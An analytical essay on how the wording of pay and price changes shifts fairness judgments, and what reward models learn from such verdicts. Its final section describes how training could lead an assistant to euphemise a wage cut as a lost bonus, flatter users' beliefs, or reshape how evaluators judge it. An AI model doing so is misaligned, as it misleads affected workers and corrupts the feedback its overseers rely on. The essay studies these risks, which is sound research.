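In *When Goliath sells to David*, Jauernig, Uhl and Pies (2024) compared how people judge two sellers who profit from the same crisis. Some participants read that a hospital desperate for staff hires a caregiver at 30 percent above the usual wage. Others read that a hospital desperate for face masks buys them from a wholesaler at 30 percent above the usual price. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the higher wage or price was fair. Among the 491 people who passed an attention check, the average rating was 5.41 for the caregiver and 2.88 for the wholesaler, a gap of about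 one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a survey experiment. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analyses.

The gap is large, but it is not a framing effect in the strict sense, because the extra money goes to a different person and pays for a different thing. A consistent judge might think that a hospital worker deserves more during a pandemic, or that a caregiver needs the money and a wholesaler does not. An experimenter could test the wording alone by describing the same self-employed nurse to every participant, as someone who "earns a 30 percent higher wage" in one version and "charges a 30 percent higher price" in the other.

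Jauernig and colleagues favor the explanation that people find a transaction fairer when the weaker party profits from it. To test this, they asked about half of the participants how far they agreed that a hospital is generally more powerful than the seller. Average agreement was 4.99 for the caregiver and 4.13 for the wholesaler, so people saw the caregiver as the weaker seller. Participants who thought the seller weaker also thought the increase fairer. The results did not support a rival explanation, that people are suspicious of anyone they see as a seller, because the other half of the participants saw the caregiver as more of a seller than the wholesaler, with averages of 4.82 and 4.14.

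Power probably accounts for only a small part of the difference, though. In the researchers' regression, the fairness rating was 0.46 points higher for each additional point of agreement that the hospital was more powerful than the caregiver. The two sellers were 0.86 points apart on the power question, so power would account for about 0.4 points (0.46 × 0.86) of the 2.5-point difference. The coefficients also imply that participants who gave the middle answer to every question about the seller's power, intentions and income would still have rated the wholesaler's increase almost two points less fair than the caregiver's.

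Another difficulty is that the researchers measured beliefs about power but did not vary them. Some participants may have thought the wholesaler was powerful because they already disapproved of the price. The same problem applies to the belief that one side gains only if the other loses. In the wholesaler version, 49 percent of participants believed this about the deal, about twice as many as in the caregiver version, and those who did tended to rate the increase as less fair.

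### Surcharges, labels and other people's discounts

Some recent pricing experiments come closer to holding the money constant. Restaurants have begun to charge for things that used to be free, such as extra wasabi or ketchup. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Size Doesn’t Matter*, predicted that diners would react badly to such a charge even if the total bill stayed the same. Across five studies, they found that a surcharge on a free item put people off, and that even a one-cent charge made the restaurant seem less fair and people less inclined to return.

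A cent makes no difference to anyone's budget, so people must have been reacting to what the charge meant. Lee and colleagues think that customers take a free item as a gesture of goodwill, like a favor between friends, and that charging for it breaks the norms of such a relationship. In line with this, the effect disappeared when the researchers got participants to think in terms of exchange, where each side looks after its own interests. The result also fits the idea of a reference transaction, since any charge is a loss to the customer if wasabi is usually free.

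A separate charge does not always annoy people. Lee and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly found that when sellers split a price into a base price and a small surcharge, buyers tend to underestimate the total and buy more. The reaction seems to depend on whether buyers expected to get the item for free.

The label on a charge can also matter. Lee and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which Sheng and colleagues found that buyers considered the same add-on charge fairer when the seller called it "shipping and handling" rather than a "surcharge". This is probably the later pricing result closest to the 1986 discount pair. But even here the label may carry information, since "shipping and handling" refers to a cost that the seller has to cover, while "surcharge" gives no reason for the charge.

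Personalized prices can also make customers feel worse treated even when their own price stays the same. In *Consumer Behavior under Benevolent Price Discrimination*, Erlei, Brenig and Engelbrecht (2024) tested this with small amounts of real money. In the main version of their game, participants with high incomes could buy a good worth 150 coins from either of two stores for 100 coins. After two rounds, one store began offering it for 50 coins to participants with low incomes, who until then could not afford it. High-income participants still paid 100 coins and had to give up 10 coins to change stores.

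In the first three of the six studies, between 30 and 40 percent of buyers consistently avoided the store with the discount. It made little difference whether incomes depended on luck or performance on a task. Many of those who paid to leave said the store had unfairly passed them over. Leaving was a cheap way to protest, since the ten coins it cost were worth only three cents, but giving an opinion in a telephone survey costs nothing.

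The richer buyers' own price stayed the same, but the outcome changed because other people now paid less. The richer buyers' reaction could reflect a stable dislike of unequal prices and have nothing to do with wording. A framing test would keep both prices fixed and describe the difference either as a discount for poorer customers or as a premium for richer ones, as in Schelling's tax example.

### Which findings have held up

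The best-replicated finding is money illusion, the tendency to judge income partly by its face value. It appeared in the United States and in Beijing, and the effect in the 2021 replication was almost exactly as large as in the original study. However, researchers tested it mostly by asking who is happier or better off, rather than what is fair.

The inflation pair has replicated in part. The gap appeared among executives and among most of the student groups in Verona, and Kaur found a larger one in India using somewhat different figures. It didn't appear among students of economics and mathematics, which suggests that the tendency is common but that some kinds of people don't share it. The public's hostility to price increases in a shortage has also replicated only in part, since the American figure was at most slightly more than half the Canadian one.

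The later evidence for the other two pairs is indirect. The answers about food in Indian villages resemble the bonus result, and the experiments on surcharges resemble the discount result, but the researchers didn't repeat the original question in either case. There seems to be no preregistered replication of any of the three pairs, although psychologists have revisited related work. For example, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman repeated the problems from Thaler's 1999 review of how people sort their money into separate mental accounts. The evidence for the contrast between a wage cut and a withdrawn bonus still appears to come mainly from telephone interviews with 198 Canadians in the mid-1980s.

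## Is it a mistake to judge the same outcome differently?

The different verdicts in the 1986 surveys are a mistake only if the two descriptions fit the same outcome, or nearly the same, and nothing besides the outcome affects what is fair. People have disputed both conditions. Even a perfect replication of the surveys would not show that anyone had judged wrongly.

### How equal are the three pairs?

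No pair has exactly equal outcomes. In the inflation pair, the pay cut reduces workers' purchasing power by 7 percent, while the 5 percent raise under 12 percent inflation reduces it by 6.25 percent. A raise of about 4.2 percent would have matched the cut (0.93 × 1.12 ≈ 1.042). Kahneman and colleagues called the two changes in real income "approximately the same".

The two pay cuts in the bonus pair differ by a similar amount. A 10 percent bonus on a wage of $100 brings total pay to $110, so losing it cuts total pay by 10/110, or about 9.1 percent, while the wage cut is a full 10 percent. The stories otherwise match well, since both changes last a year and both groups of workers had been earning about the average for their community.

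Both car buyers pay $200 more than they would have before. But if the list price is the same in both stories, the buyer who loses the discount still pays $200 less than the buyer who faces the surcharge. The payments would be identical if the dealer used to charge $10,000 and now charges $10,200 in both stories, but then the list price would have to be $10,000 in the surcharge story and $10,200 in the discount story. The interviewers gave no total price, so respondents could have imagined either situation, and in both the stories differ in more than their wording.

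In all three pairs, the version that more people condemned is also slightly worse for the worker or buyer, so a consistent judge could condemn it and accept the other. In the inflation pair, for example, someone who objects to any real pay loss above 6.5 percent would condemn the 7 percent loss and accept the 6.25 percent loss. But to produce the whole 40-point gap, about 40 percent of the public would need a cutoff between those two figures, which is hard to believe.

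Other answers also suggest that such small differences hardly matter. In the 1986 surveys, 61 percent objected to the 10 percent wage cut, while 77 percent objected to a 5 percent cut by a profitable company. In Kaur's study of Indian villages, the wage cut cost workers 5 percent of their purchasing power and the raise below inflation cost them about 4.5 percent (1.05 / 1.10 ≈ 0.955). The share of respondents who judged the wage change unfair differed by 55 percentage points between the two cases, although the losses differed by only about half a point.

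The car pair is harder to defend as a test of wording alone, because the final prices may differ by the full amount of the increase. The amount of money can't explain the different judgments in the two wage pairs.

### The case for calling it an error

The simplest argument for calling this a mistake is that fairness depends on what an act does to people, and a wage cut and a lost bonus affect them in nearly the same way. If so, anyone who condemns one and accepts the other must be wrong about at least one of them, though the argument doesn't establish which.

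In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) explains how such errors could arise. People usually accept a problem as worded and don't work out the alternatives, just as few of us recognize 137 × 24 as 3,288 without multiplying. Whatever comes to mind most easily then influences the answer most, and Kahneman saw no reason to think it also matters most. Expertise may not help. Experienced physicians were swayed as much as patients were when researchers described surgery by its 90 percent survival rate instead of its 10 percent death rate.

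Schelling's example of tax relief for children gives the error view its best support, because there the conflict is a matter of arithmetic. McCaffery and Baron (2003), in *Framing and Taxation*, tested it with figures like these:

| Couple's income | Tax with two children | Tax with no children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $33,000 | $3,000 |

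A government could call the tax difference between couples with and without children a bonus for having children or a surcharge for having none, and every couple would pay the same tax either way. Someone who thinks the rich should not get a larger bonus than the poor wants the $3,000 difference for rich couples cut to the $1,000 for poor couples, or less. But someone who thinks the childless rich should pay a larger surcharge than the childless poor wants it to stay above $1,000, so no tax schedule can satisfy both.

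McCaffery and Baron asked 49 people online to judge a series of such schedules. Each person saw the same taxes described both as bonuses and as surcharges. On average, participants thought that the bonuses gave too much to high-income couples and that the surcharges took too little from them. For one-earner couples with or without children, 19 people showed this pattern and one showed the reverse. For two-earner couples, the numbers were 13 and one. The people who showed this pattern contradicted themselves, which nobody in the 1986 surveys could have done, but most participants did not.

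Kuehnhanss and Heyndels (2018) found the same reversal among 608 political decision-makers, who gave the larger premium to poor families when it was a benefit and to rich families when it was a tax. However, McCaffery and Baron report that an earlier study of 219 employees of German firms did not find the reversal, although those employees did prefer bonuses to surcharges.

Schelling's students made incompatible demands about a single number, but the respondents in 1986 judged two separate stories, so their answers to the fairness pairs don't contradict each other in the same way. By Kahneman and Tversky's test, the answers conflict only if people who compare the two stories agree that they are equivalent. Kahneman reports that the disease problem meets this test, because people nearly always say that the choice should be the same in both versions. The 1986 interviewers didn't ask people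 to compare the wage cut with the lost bonus, and some people might insist that the two differ.

A defender of the error view could reply that people might change their minds after thinking harder. Kahneman cites evidence that more thoughtful people are more consistent when they see both versions of a problem. But that research does not show what they would conclude about wages.

Another way to defend the view is to choose the moral standard in advance. *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* (2025), a handbook chapter, uses utilitarianism as its standard, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. By that standard, if the lost bonus and the wage cut have the same consequences, they must get the same verdict, whatever people think on reflection. But the chapter does not directly defend utilitarianism, so it gives someone who believes that promises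 matter in themselves little reason to change their mind.

### Information in the choice of words

People who react to wording may simply be using information. A speaker's choice of words depends partly on what the speaker knows and thinks, so a listener can learn something from it, and it would be irrational to ignore this if it is relevant. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore proposed a stricter test than logical equivalence, which requires only that each description is true whenever the other is. Two descriptions are "information equivalent" only if a listener can draw no relevant conclusion from the speaker's choice between them. Logically equivalent descriptions can fail this test.

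The argument needs only a little probability theory. Let C be some background fact, and suppose that speakers are more likely to use description A when C is true than when it is false. If A and B are the only options, it follows that

P(C | speaker says A) > P(C | speaker says B)

To see how this could apply to pay, suppose half of all employers regard a yearly payment to their staff as optional and the other half regard it as owed. The payment is called a "bonus" by 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, and everyone else calls it "pay". Someone who hears "bonus" should then think it 80 percent likely that the employer regards the money as optional, and someone who hears "pay" should think it 20 percent likely. The numbers are invented, but "bonus" would suggest an optional payment whenever employers who regard it as optional use the word more often than those who regard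 it as owed.

*Framing Effects and Rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, describes experiments on whether real speakers behave like this. In one, people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83 percent of the people with mostly white dice said how often black had come up, compared with 36 percent of those with mostly black dice. People seem to mention whatever is more common than they expected.

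Listeners pick up on this without being told. In another experiment, researchers gave participants a full glass of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants chose the glass that had started out full more often when asked for a half-empty cup.

A speaker's opinion can also affect the wording. People who read about a brilliant research team were more likely to describe it by its success rate than people who read about a hopeless team, even though both teams had the same success rate. So a listener who thinks better of a team after hearing about its successes is making a reasonable inference.

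It is less clear how much of this carries over to other framing effects. Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether leaked information matters much in choices between gambles, such as the disease problem, though they did find a hint that it plays a role. When people described that problem for a committee, 81 percent of those who preferred the certain option spoke of the lives it would save, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble.

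A reasonable inference about a speaker can lead to a poor judgment about the world. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people a report that girls and boys do equally well in math. One version said that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and the other said that boys do as well as girls. Readers were then asked which group was naturally more skilled. Among those who did not mention these sentences as influencing their answer, 77 percent chose boys after the first version and 35 percent after the second. People who were better at detecting implied meanings were more likely to be swayed, so the effect did not come from poor comprehension. But the report gave evidence of equality, and a hint about the writer's assumptions was not a good reason to conclude otherwise.

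When people judge fairness, though, a hint about someone's attitude may be exactly the information they need. Many people think that an employer who exploits a recession acts worse than one who tries to be decent, even if the workers lose the same amount. But in the surveys, the words came from an interviewer, not an employer, and nobody recorded what respondents inferred from them. Information leaked by the wording could explain the direction of the gaps, but there is no evidence that it could explain a gap of 40 points.

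### Plans, debts and promises

Another defense is based on how the worker is affected. People sign leases, take out loans and have children expecting their income to continue. Taking away money they rely on can therefore do more harm than withholding the same amount from someone who never expected it. If fairness depends on the harm done, the reference point matters morally.

The two cases in the inflation pair are not financially equivalent for someone with a fixed debt. Suppose a worker who earned $100 a day has a mortgage that takes $30 of it. After the 7 percent cut, $63 is left for everything else. After the 5 percent raise, $75 is left, which buys what about $67 bought before prices rose 12 percent. The worker is about $4 a day better off with the raise because inflation has reduced the real cost of the mortgage. A tenant whose rent rises with other prices gains almost nothing, and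 someone who holds cash loses because inflation reduces what it can buy.

Kahneman's lecture gives this view some support. He compares two people who have just heard from their brokers. One person's wealth has fallen from 4 million to 3 million, while the other's has risen from 1 million to 1.1 million. The richer person has more reason to be satisfied overall, but the poorer one is probably happier that day. Kahneman argued that emotions respond to changes, and that following a theory of choice that ignores the pain of losing does not make people's actual experience as good as it could be. If he is right, a judge who cares about well-being should care about reference points too.

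People also seem to respect other people's reference points when they divide money. Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko (2014) let participants redistribute unequal sums between two strangers. Participants almost completely equalized the sums when the strangers did not know what they had started with, but redistributed significantly less when the strangers did know. In a separate experiment, respondents set a lower tax rate for someone who had become rich by luck five years ago than for someone who had done so one year ago, presumably because the first person had had longer to get used to being rich.

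However, people also get used to terms that were unfair from the start, like the long-underpaid worker whose reference wage is low. *What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) treats past experience in a market as a reference point for fairness judgments. If that is right, two people could disagree about whether the same price is fair only because they had shopped in different places.

Defenders can avoid some of this by counting only expectations that the other party encouraged and that people reasonably relied on. That rules out many lucky windfalls, but it also weakens the defense of the survey verdicts, because a family that spends a yearly bonus on school fees relies on it as much as it would on wages.

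### Rational framing

According to all the arguments so far, it would be irrational to judge one outcome in two ways while knowing that it is the same outcome and has the same significance. In *Rational Framing Effects* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez disagrees, arguing that a person can fully understand that two descriptions fit one act and still reasonably value it differently under each.

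One of Bermúdez's main examples is Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy who must sacrifice his daughter before the goddess Artemis will let his fleet sail. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people. He would also rather fail his ships and people than murder his daughter. But following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act, and he knows it, so his preferences are circular. Bermúdez does not think this makes Agamemnon irrational, because each description brings out a real reason and neither cancels the other.

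Bermúdez does not defend every framing effect. Someone who learns that "75 percent lean" and "25 percent fat" mean the same thing and still prefers beef with the first label is being irrational, because neither label highlights a reason that the other omits.

A critic could describe Agamemnon more simply. Other things being equal, he prefers to obey the gods and prefers not to kill his child. Here he can't do both, so he has two conflicting reasons and no final preference, which breaks no rule of consistency. Alternatively, if it matters to him whether he acts as a servant of the goddess or as a murderer, we could treat that as part of the outcome. The two descriptions would then refer to different outcomes.

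Published commentaries on Bermúdez's paper disagree. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, finds Bermúdez unconvincing and objects that he says too little about whether the frames in these experiments are equivalent. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks Bermúdez is too cautious and that moral reasons may explain changes of judgment even in many of the standard experiments.

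A wage cut looks more like Agamemnon's problem than like the ground beef example, because "ending an extra the company can no longer justify" and "breaking faith with the staff" could both be true of one decision, and both give reasons that matter. Unlike Agamemnon, though, the respondents in 1986 did not know both descriptions. An owner deciding whether to cut the money would also need some further rule for choosing between them.

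### Where the views disagree about the pairs

Applied to the three pairs, the four views give different results:

| View | Pay cut and raise below inflation | Surcharge and lost discount | Wage cut and lost bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Mistake | Mistake, unless the final price matters | Mistake |
| Information | Weak defense | Good defense | Good defense |
| Reference points | Good defense for people with fixed debts | Weak defense | Weak defense |
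| Rational framing | Possible only for people who see that both are losses | Possible, but the reasons seem slight | Most plausible case |

The two views disagree most about the bonus. On the information view, the label suggests that the employer never promised the money, so it is reasonable to judge its loss more leniently. On the reference-point view, the fact that the workers received it every year matters more than the label, and the 80 percent who accepted its withdrawal were probably too lenient. Which view is right depends on whether an employer's obligations come from what it promised or from what it led people to rely on, a question that philosophers and courts have argued about independently of framing experiments.

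For the car, the list price is informative because it suggests what dealers normally charge. A dealer who charges more than the list price during a shortage therefore seems more likely to be exploiting the shortage than a dealer who stops offering a discount. But few buyers will have made plans that depend on getting $200 off a car they do not yet own, so the reference-point view gives little reason to treat the two increases differently.

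The inflation pair is the case most likely to show a plain mistake. The story states both the inflation rate and the size of the raise, so respondents did not have to guess. The interviewers said the company had decided to increase salaries "only" 5 percent, which suggests a shortfall, yet 78 percent of respondents found this acceptable. The mathematics students in Verona showed no gap, which is also consistent with a mistake.

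The wide gap among business executives is harder to explain as an arithmetic error. They may have thought about debts, or about how raises below inflation are common and pay cuts are rare. Whether or not this is a mistake, we can't tell from the two verdicts which one people should give up. Someone who notices the inconsistency could decide that the pay cut was acceptable or that the raise was unfair.

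### Are moral intuitions reliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong drew a much broader conclusion from framing effects in 2008. He argued that they undermine moral intuitions, the moral beliefs people hold without inferring them from anything else. In his view, people need independent support for an intuition if they form it in circumstances where intuitions are unreliable and they ought to know this. Framing effects make intuitions unreliable in many circumstances, and by now we ought to know that. So in those circumstances, the fact that an act seems wrong is not enough to justify believing that it is.

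Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts the first step of Sinnott-Armstrong's argument but objects that he never measured the size of the problem. A frame can influence some people's judgments even if most people would have answered the same way regardless. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if its holder should put the chance of error as high as 45 percent, so Demaree-Cotton set out to estimate how often framing changes people's judgments.

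Demaree-Cotton estimates how often order determines a person's judgment by subtracting one percentage from another. In a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man selling a used Mazda lies to the buyer about a defect. When participants read first about a buyer who was a stranger and later about one who was a friend, 88 percent rated the lie to the friend as worse. When the friend came first, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton therefore estimates a 22 percent chance that the order determined a given person's judgment and a 78 percent chance that it did not. Across the 30 statistically significant effects in the studies Demaree-Cotton collected, an average of about 80 percent of people would have given the same answer either way. Demaree-Cotton thinks this is probably reliable enough for an intuition to count as justified unless there is some other reason to doubt it.

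By the same method, the figures for the fairness pairs are lower: 60 percent for inflation, 71 percent for the car and 59 percent for the bonus. The figure for Kaur's villages is only 45 percent. Pay and prices are very much everyday matters, so these results are some evidence against Demaree-Cotton's suspicion that framing effects would be weaker for everyday questions than for unusual philosophical dilemmas, such as those in which a runaway trolley threatens to kill people.

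The comparison is imperfect, however, because most of the collected studies changed the order of the questions, not the description of an act. The few that changed the wording replaced a character such as "John" with "you", which Demaree-Cotton argues may be a morally relevant change. One could say the same about replacing a wage with a bonus.

The subtraction gives the minimum share of people who would switch judgments between the two descriptions, not the error rate. Each person who switches is wrong under only one description. If people are equally likely to hear either, a 41-point gap shows only that the average error rate is at least about 20 percent, well below Sinnott-Armstrong's 45 percent.

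Ordinary disagreement raises the estimated error rate, because many of these people would have disagreed with each other however the interviewer described the case. If both the wage cut and the lost bonus were acceptable, then 61 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other were wrong, an average of roughly 40 percent. If both were unfair, the average is roughly 60 percent. These calculations also assume that the two acts deserve the same verdict. If an employer owes its staff a wage but not a bonus, someone who condemns the cut and accepts the loss of the bonus has made no error.

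## What does a reward model learn from verdicts that depend on the description?

A reward model learns to give the scores that best predict the recorded verdicts, whether or not the people who gave those verdicts were mistaken. Its score for a pay cut therefore depends on how often the data call the cut a "wage cut" or a "lost bonus", and on whether its input includes those words. The 1986 percentages are enough to work out what the model learns with and without them.

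### Separating the outcome from the frame

Suppose that the outcome and the description each influence the verdict, and that their influences add up. If p is the share of people who call an act unfair, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = u(outcome) + f(frame)

The left side is the log-odds of "unfair", using natural logarithms. It is zero when opinion is evenly divided, positive when most people object and negative when most people accept the act. The outcome term u is how unfair the act seems apart from its wording, and the frame term f is how much the wording shifts the log-odds.

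The Bradley-Terry formula uses the same log-odds scale. Suppose annotators compare a reply that calls the act unfair with one that calls it acceptable, and each picks the reply that matches their own verdict. The best-fitting rewards for the two replies then differ by the log-odds of an "unfair" verdict, so if a new description of the act shifts those log-odds, it shifts the difference in reward by the same amount.

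In the survey by Kahneman and colleagues, 61 percent objected to the wage cut, so the log-odds of objecting are ln(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45. For the lost bonus, 20 percent objected, so the log-odds are about −1.39. If the two stories have the same outcome, u is the same in both, and subtracting one log-odds from the other leaves only the difference between the frame terms.

| Pair | Log-odds, harsher description | Log-odds, milder description | Frame gap |
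|---|---|---|---|
| Pay cut / raise below inflation | 0.49 | −1.27 | 1.76 |
| Surcharge / lost discount | 0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 |
| Wage cut / lost bonus | 0.45 | −1.39 | 1.83 |

(The last row seems to be off by 0.01 because of rounding.) A gap of 1.83 means the harsher description multiplies the odds of "unfair" by about 6.3. The margins of error are wide (0.5 to 0.65 either way), so the order of the three gaps may be due to chance. By comparison, the log-odds of "unfair" were 1.96 lower when people heard that a company cutting wages was losing money rather than making a profit.

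The equation describes groups, not individuals. It also counts the whole difference as a framing effect, although part of it may come from differences in money. That part could be large for the car.

### A model that receives only the outcome

Some training data leave out the wording. Imagine a developer who builds pay-planning software and stores public fairness ratings next to a few numbers: total pay before the change, total pay after it and the company's profit. Each person who gave a rating had read some description, but the record doesn't include it. If a share w of them read "wage cut" and the rest read "lost bonus", the model learns the average:

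share "unfair" = 0.61w + 0.20(1 − w)

If nine in ten items say "wage cut", the model learns that 56.9 percent of people consider the act unfair. If only one in ten do, it learns 24.1 percent. The majority verdict changes when w, the share of items that say "wage cut", is 0.30/0.41, or about 73 percent, although nobody has changed their mind and the workers lose the same amount of money. Collecting more ratings only brings the model closer to this average, and taking a majority vote among many annotators doesn't help if they all read the same mixture.

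The mixture will often depend on where the texts came from. A union is likely to write about wage cuts in its newsletter, while a company is likely to announce changes to the bonus scheme. A developer who collects mostly company announcements would end up with a more lenient model without having decided what is fair.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe this problem in terms of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgments but does not reach the model. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such judgments ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats each of the others. That ranking can differ from one based on how much good the replies do on average. In their example, a college-advice chatbot learns from its customers' preferences. Most of the customers are well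 off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor students. The few who need a grant would benefit a great deal from the information, but a comparison records only which reply someone preferred, not how much it mattered to them, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

When the frame is hidden, comparisons can also lose information about how strongly people feel. If people who read "wage cut" are outraged and people who read "lost bonus" are mildly content, the comparisons won't show that the first group feels more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover each option's average value from such comparisons, even from an unlimited number.

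A developer can at least detect that something is missing. "Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proposes training a model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. The method was tested on a dataset in which some annotators had judged replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When the model was trained on one kind of judgment at a time, the text accounted for 89 and 77 percent of the variation in scores, but when the two were mixed, it accounted for only 53 percent. If the percentage fell similarly for ratings of pay cuts, that would warn a developer that something unrecorded had affected the verdicts, but it wouldn't show what that was or whether it ought to count.

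Storing the wording doesn't remove all the hidden context either, because people can think of different reference points when they hear the same words, as respondents apparently did with the car dealer's discount. The question annotators answer is also a frame. Developers usually ask which reply is better, and *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) suggests that never asking which is worse may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad replies.

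### A model that reads the description

Reward models for language models normally read the text, so they can learn that most people call a wage cut "unfair" and a lost bonus "acceptable." A model that learns this does better on the usual test of a reward model, which is how well it predicts verdicts it has not seen. With equal numbers of the two descriptions, a model that follows the wording predicts 70.5 percent of verdicts correctly (the average of 61 and 80), while a model that ignores the wording can do no better than 59.5 percent. Accuracy can also fail to reveal damage to the reward itself. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted enough labels to halve the reward signal, and accuracy barely changed.

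The effect depends on who chooses the words. If the user does, the assistant can't change them, and its verdict will tend to suit the user's description. A worker who writes that the company has cut wages will tend to hear that this was unfair, and a manager who writes that the company has ended the annual bonus, that it was acceptable.

The assistant can change the wording of a description when it writes the description itself. Suppose a company uses the assistant to draft an announcement, and the reward is the log-odds that readers will find the decision acceptable. A draft that announces a wage cut scores −0.45, while one that announces the end of a bonus scores 1.39. Rewording the decision raises the reward by 1.83 without making the workers any better off.

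Some answers in the 1986 surveys suggest that people judge mainly by the type of act and not the amount. If so, the assistant would gain much less by proposing a smaller cut.

Optimization then enlarges the effect. With the drift penalty β from the standard training objective, the best possible system produces each text with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward / β)

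Suppose the starting model writes "wage cut" in half its drafts and "end of the bonus" in the other half. The trained system chooses the bonus wording 86 percent of the time with β = 1 and about 98 percent with β = 0.5, even though the wording changed the verdicts of only around four in ten people, on the lowest estimate.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this for systems that agree with users' false beliefs. Training makes a behavior more common if it tends to go with high reward among the starting model's replies. When optimization is weak and the reward model fits people's choices exactly, whether the behavior becomes more or less common depends on the average log-odds that annotators favor replies that show it. The frame gap is the same kind of quantity.

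The researchers also tested the prediction. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When a system generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, it agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

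Rewording might be a smaller problem than these figures suggest, for two reasons. By the same mathematics, training amplifies only what the starting model already does sometimes, so a model that never redescribes a pay cut will not learn to do so. And annotators who see both announcements side by side may notice that they describe the same decision and mark down the euphemism. The calculation fits best when people have judged the descriptions separately and the reward model makes the comparison.

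However, a system that talks to the same people for a long time could change how they judge, as well as how a single announcement is worded. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can influence the state of mind in which people evaluate them. In one example, Bob dislikes being shown conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100, but once it has drawn him in, he rates each further one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it has more than two rounds. Likewise, a payroll assistant that taught staff to think of part of their pay as a bonus would receive milder verdicts later.

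Carroll and colleagues call a problem like Bob's normatively ambiguous because no single behavior is best by the standards of both his states of mind. The same influence can seem welcome if the story changes but the numbers don't, so they suspect that the right objective may depend on more than the mathematical structure.

One repair is to train the reward model to give equal scores to texts that mean the same thing. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tried this in *reWordBench* after finding that leading reward models changed their rankings when harmless details of the text changed. For mathematical problems, swapping the format of the final answers reduced one model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent. On ordinary chat prompts, such changes lowered a standard model's accuracy by 15.3 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for the model retrained on paraphrases.

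To apply this to pay, a developer would first have to decide that "wage cut" and "lost bonus" are paraphrases. Anyone who thinks the word "bonus" carries relevant information will dispute that. The two descriptions would then need the same score. If the developer doesn't choose it, training will settle on a compromise that depends on how often each wording occurs, which leaves the text-reading model with much the same problem as the model that received only the outcome.

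### Why more verdicts do not settle the question

It would be better to learn the outcome term u and discard the frame term. Unfortunately, the verdicts don't determine u.

Suppose first that every such pay reduction in the data appears as a "wage cut". The verdicts then determine only the sum u + f, which is 0.45. Perhaps people find the act somewhat unfair and the description is neutral (u = 0.45, f = 0), or perhaps most people would accept the act if the description were less loaded (u = −1.39, f = 1.83). Adding any number c to u and subtracting it from f leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged.

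Data with both descriptions supply two equations:

u + f(wage cut) = 0.45

u + f(lost bonus) = −1.39

There are now three unknowns. The difference between the two frame terms has to be 1.83, but we can still add any c to u and subtract it from both frame terms without changing a single prediction. Here are some of the possibilities:

| Assumption | u | Would call the act unfair under a neutral description |
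|---|---|---|
| "Wage cut" is neutral | 0.45 | 61% |
| "Lost bonus" is neutral | −1.39 | 20% |
| Neutral lies halfway between them | −0.47 | 38% |
| Both descriptions make the act sound milder than it is | 1.00 | 73% |

The last row matters because people often assume that the truth lies somewhere between two conflicting answers. Nothing in the data requires that.

More data of the same kind would not determine c. Extra respondents would only make the figures 0.45 and −1.39 more precise, and a third description would add one equation but also one new unknown.

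Judgments of other outcomes do help the developer compare outcomes. If people judge a 5 percent and a 10 percent reduction under both descriptions, and each description adds the same amount for both reductions, the developer can work out how much worse the larger one seems, because c cancels. A system that only has to rank outcomes could then do without a neutral description. But a system that has to tell someone whether an act is unfair needs c, because c determines whether u is above or below zero.

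Even the ranking of outcomes is reliable only if the effects of the outcome and the frame on the verdict are additive. In Schelling's tax example, changing the description reverses the ranking, so the effects are not additive.

Recent theory on biased feedback runs into the same difficulty. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) imagines two possible worlds that differ only in certain hard cases. For example, A might be the better action in one world, with 60 percent of labels favoring it, while B is better in the other, with only 40 percent favoring it. Either way, 60 percent of the labels favor A. Gaikwad concludes that the loss from such bias shrinks as labels accumulate, and that flagging the hard cases is enough to overcome it. But with two actions, as in this example, the labels look the same in both worlds, so the learner would also have to know whether they tend to favor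 the better action or the worse one.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for an AI system that watches someone choose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the person mistakes 40 percent of its failures for successes, so it seems to them to succeed 70 percent of the time. An unbiased person who starts with the same beliefs, and whose option really does succeed 70 percent of the time, would behave identically, so the system cannot tell by watching, for however long, which of the two it is observing.

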